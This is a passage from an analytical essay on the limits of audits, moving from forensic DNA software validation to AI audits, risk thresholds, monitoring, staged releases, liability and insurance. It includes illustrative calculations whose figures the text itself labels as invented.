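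In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that audits often provide more comfort than information. An organisation that expects an audit creates procedures and records for the auditor to check, and the auditor may check those instead of the work itself. When an audit fails, people usually demand more auditing, so failures are seldom treated as evidence against the practice.

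American forensic laboratories use software to estimate how strongly DNA from a crime scene points to a suspect, and must first test the software on the kinds of sample they handle. Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026), in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, compared five reports on such tests with the relevant standard, ASB 018. All five could pass as compliant. The standard's developers wanted laboratories to restrict use of the software where it had failed, but none of the reports set such limits. The standard often required laboratories only to "address" or "consider" a subject, which they could do with little or no testing.

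In *United States v. Anderson*, the court nevertheless counted compliance with this kind of standard in favour of admitting the software's results as evidence. Jin and colleagues did not examine whether the software had given wrong results in any particular case. The laboratories had also done the testing themselves, and outside auditors might have been stricter.

Critics fear that AI audits will go the same way. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) argues that current approaches "can be actively harmful", partly because fixed standards soon go out of date and companies can use their own audits for "safety-washing". It proposes a permanent board to keep the standards current. In September 2026, Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard yet defined a rigorous AI audit. Lilian Edwards,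 a law professor interviewed by Krywko, called a plan to give auditors desks inside AI companies "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

Supporters of partial audits compare them with the evidence readers would have without them. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), AI safety claims still rest entirely on tests by the companies or by assessors they choose. In *The Launch of AVERI*, which introduces a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing, Brundage argues that AI receives far less outside scrutiny than technologies that could kill fewer people in a single incident. Brundage also worries that deadline and profit pressure will lead auditors to produce many low-quality audits.

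Limited outside scrutiny has already exposed weak arguments. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined one part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. For example, METR considered a survey on the use of Anthropic's model to be little evidence about the overall risk. Audits can also have consequences. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) cites the fine Britain's data protection regulator gave TikTok for misusing children's data, but warns that powerful interests can use audits to look accountable without being so.

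Whether partial assurance is better than none depends on what people do with it. In the earlier invented example, passing an audit that caught 60% of faults lowered the risk of a fault from 30% to 16%. If customers use the system as before, expected harm falls by nearly half. But if they use it twice as much because it passed, expected harm rises slightly, because 2 × 16% is more than 30%. Dropping a safeguard that prevented half of the harm has the same effect. A weak audit is therefore most useful when readers know it is weak and keep their other safeguards.

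### When the same risk is acceptable

Suppose that two pieces of software have passed their audits, each with a posterior risk of 2%. One issues refunds for an online shop, and the other controls safety valves at chemical plants. All the figures are invented:

| | Refund software | Valve software |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior risk | 2% | 2% |
| Loss if there is a fault | £5 million | £5 billion |
| Expected loss | £100,000 | £100 million |
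| Benefit of using the software | £1 million | £60 million |
| Expected result | £900,000 gain | £40 million loss |

The shop should use its software and the plants should not, although the probability of a fault is the same. The plants would break even at a posterior risk of 1.2% (£60 million ÷ £5 billion), so their managers need good evidence that the risk is below that, but they don't need to know it exactly.

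Now suppose that a deeper audit costs £1 million, catches 75% of the faults that the first audit missed and never fails sound software. The shop shouldn't pay for it, because even an audit that caught every fault would save the shop less than £100,000. For the plants, a second pass would lower the posterior risk to about 0.5% and make the software worth using. The software would pass 98.5% of the time, including the 0.5% of cases in which both audits missed a fault. The expected gain is:

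0.985 × £60 million − 0.005 × £5 billion ≈ £34 million

Without the deeper audit, the plants would not use the software and would gain nothing, so the audit is worth about £34 million to them, far more than it costs. If the audit also wrongly failed 10% of sound software, it would still be worth about £28 million.

If the deeper audit caught only 30% of the remaining faults, however, the risk after the software passed it would be 1.4%. The plants would still reject the software, so they would be paying for an audit that couldn't change their decision. An audit with the same blind spots as the first would be worthless to them for the same reason.

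These calculations use averages, which can make a catastrophe look manageable. Srivastava requires evaluators to examine a severe but plausible scenario separately, and does not accept a small expected loss as a reason to allow an irreversible or prohibited harm. The £5 billion also has to include a monetary value for any deaths, but Srivastava would not add such harms to financial losses.

Legislators face the same difficulty in deciding what is acceptable. Under the July text of the US House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* (2026), a bill that Congress has not passed, licensed outside bodies would assess whether the largest AI developers achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill sets thresholds for a catastrophe, such as death or serious injury to more than 50 people. But its definition of an assessment gives no acceptable probability of one, so the judgement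 would presumably fall to the assessors or a regulator.

### Measures after a pass

An auditor can attach conditions to a pass. In *United States v. Ortiz* and *United States v. Johnston*, the courts excluded DNA results because the samples fell outside the range that the laboratories had tested. They could do this only because the laboratories had stated a range. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) similarly proposes that audit reports on AI developers be able to pass a company overall but attach conditions in some areas. Meetings for a pilot would take an estimated 132 hours of the company's staff time.

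A pass can also have an expiry date. R-BED gives each piece of evidence a review date and a list of the components it depends on. In the refund example, a minor edit to the agent's instructions leaves all the evidence valid, while a major change to the model invalidates the tests of the refund limit. This takes less work than repeating every test, but someone has to list the components correctly. R-BED also has no rule yet for many small changes that add up, as the weekly updates did in the earlier example.

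Monitoring can limit the harm from faults that the audit missed, but only if staff respond in time and can contain the failure. If monitors detect 90% of failures, staff respond in time to half of those, and the response contains 80% of the ones they reach, monitoring prevents only 36% of the harm (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8). This assumes that the failures they catch would have been as harmful as the others. If a model has already given someone instructions for a weapon, staff may have no way to contain the harm.

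Vadlamani and colleagues propose making monitoring part of the audit, by continuously estimating the risk that a system in use is breaking a limit on safety or fairness. They point out that the information needed to judge an answer may arrive late or never, so these estimates are uncertain too.

Incident reporting lets a regulator combine cases that look like bad luck to each user. California requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours. Such reports can reveal that an audit wrongly passed a system, but their absence is much weaker evidence that the audit was right, because victims may not know that an AI system was involved.

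A staged release, in which a company gives the system to a small share of users first, works well for common, minor faults. A 5% trial of the refund software would limit the losses and probably expose a frequent error. A staged release does much less against rare misuse. Suppose that 100 of a system's 100 million future users would try to build a weapon with it. If the company picks 5% of users at random for the trial, the chance of including at least one of those 100 is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. Srivastava therefore doesn't accept a small trial as sufficient protection against a grave harm while the evidence is incomplete. The company also needs a tested safeguard that blocks the harm.

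### Who bears the risk and who accepted it

The calculation for the chemical plants counted the whole £5 billion loss, whoever suffered it. Suppose one company develops the valve software, runs the plants and receives the full £60 million benefit, but owns only £500 million. After an explosion it would pay out everything it had and go bankrupt, leaving others with the remaining £4.5 billion loss. Its own expected loss is therefore £10 million, not £100 million, so it would expect to profit from using the software after the first audit. The company would pay at most about £6.6 million for the deeper audit, although that audit would be worth about £74 million in total to everyone affected.

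Liability law makes a company pay for the harm it causes, but only up to what it owns. Compulsory insurance could cover the rest. At a posterior risk of 2%, an insurer that had to pay the full £5 billion would charge at least £100 million, which is more than the software is worth. After the deeper audit, a fair premium would fall to about £25 million, so the company would have a strong reason to buy that audit. Brundage also suggests that insurers take audits into account when they set prices. But insurers would need a credible estimate of the risk, which is hard to produce for a new kind of system.

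Insurance pays victims but doesn't prevent the explosion, so Srivastava records it as a transfer of risk and never as a reduction in harm. A manager's formal acceptance of a risk doesn't count as a reduction in harm either, because it doesn't make the valves any safer.

R-BED requires a named person to authorise each use of a system, with a date and an expiry. If the possible harm is severe or irreversible, that person can't be the one responsible for the evaluation or for the business. This makes it clear who accepted the risk, but it gives no say to the people exposed to it, such as those living near a plant. Being free to risk their own money doesn't entitle a company's directors to accept the risk of an explosion on those people's behalf. Brundage and colleagues make a similar point about AI, whose risks fall on outsiders with little ability to examine or contest them.
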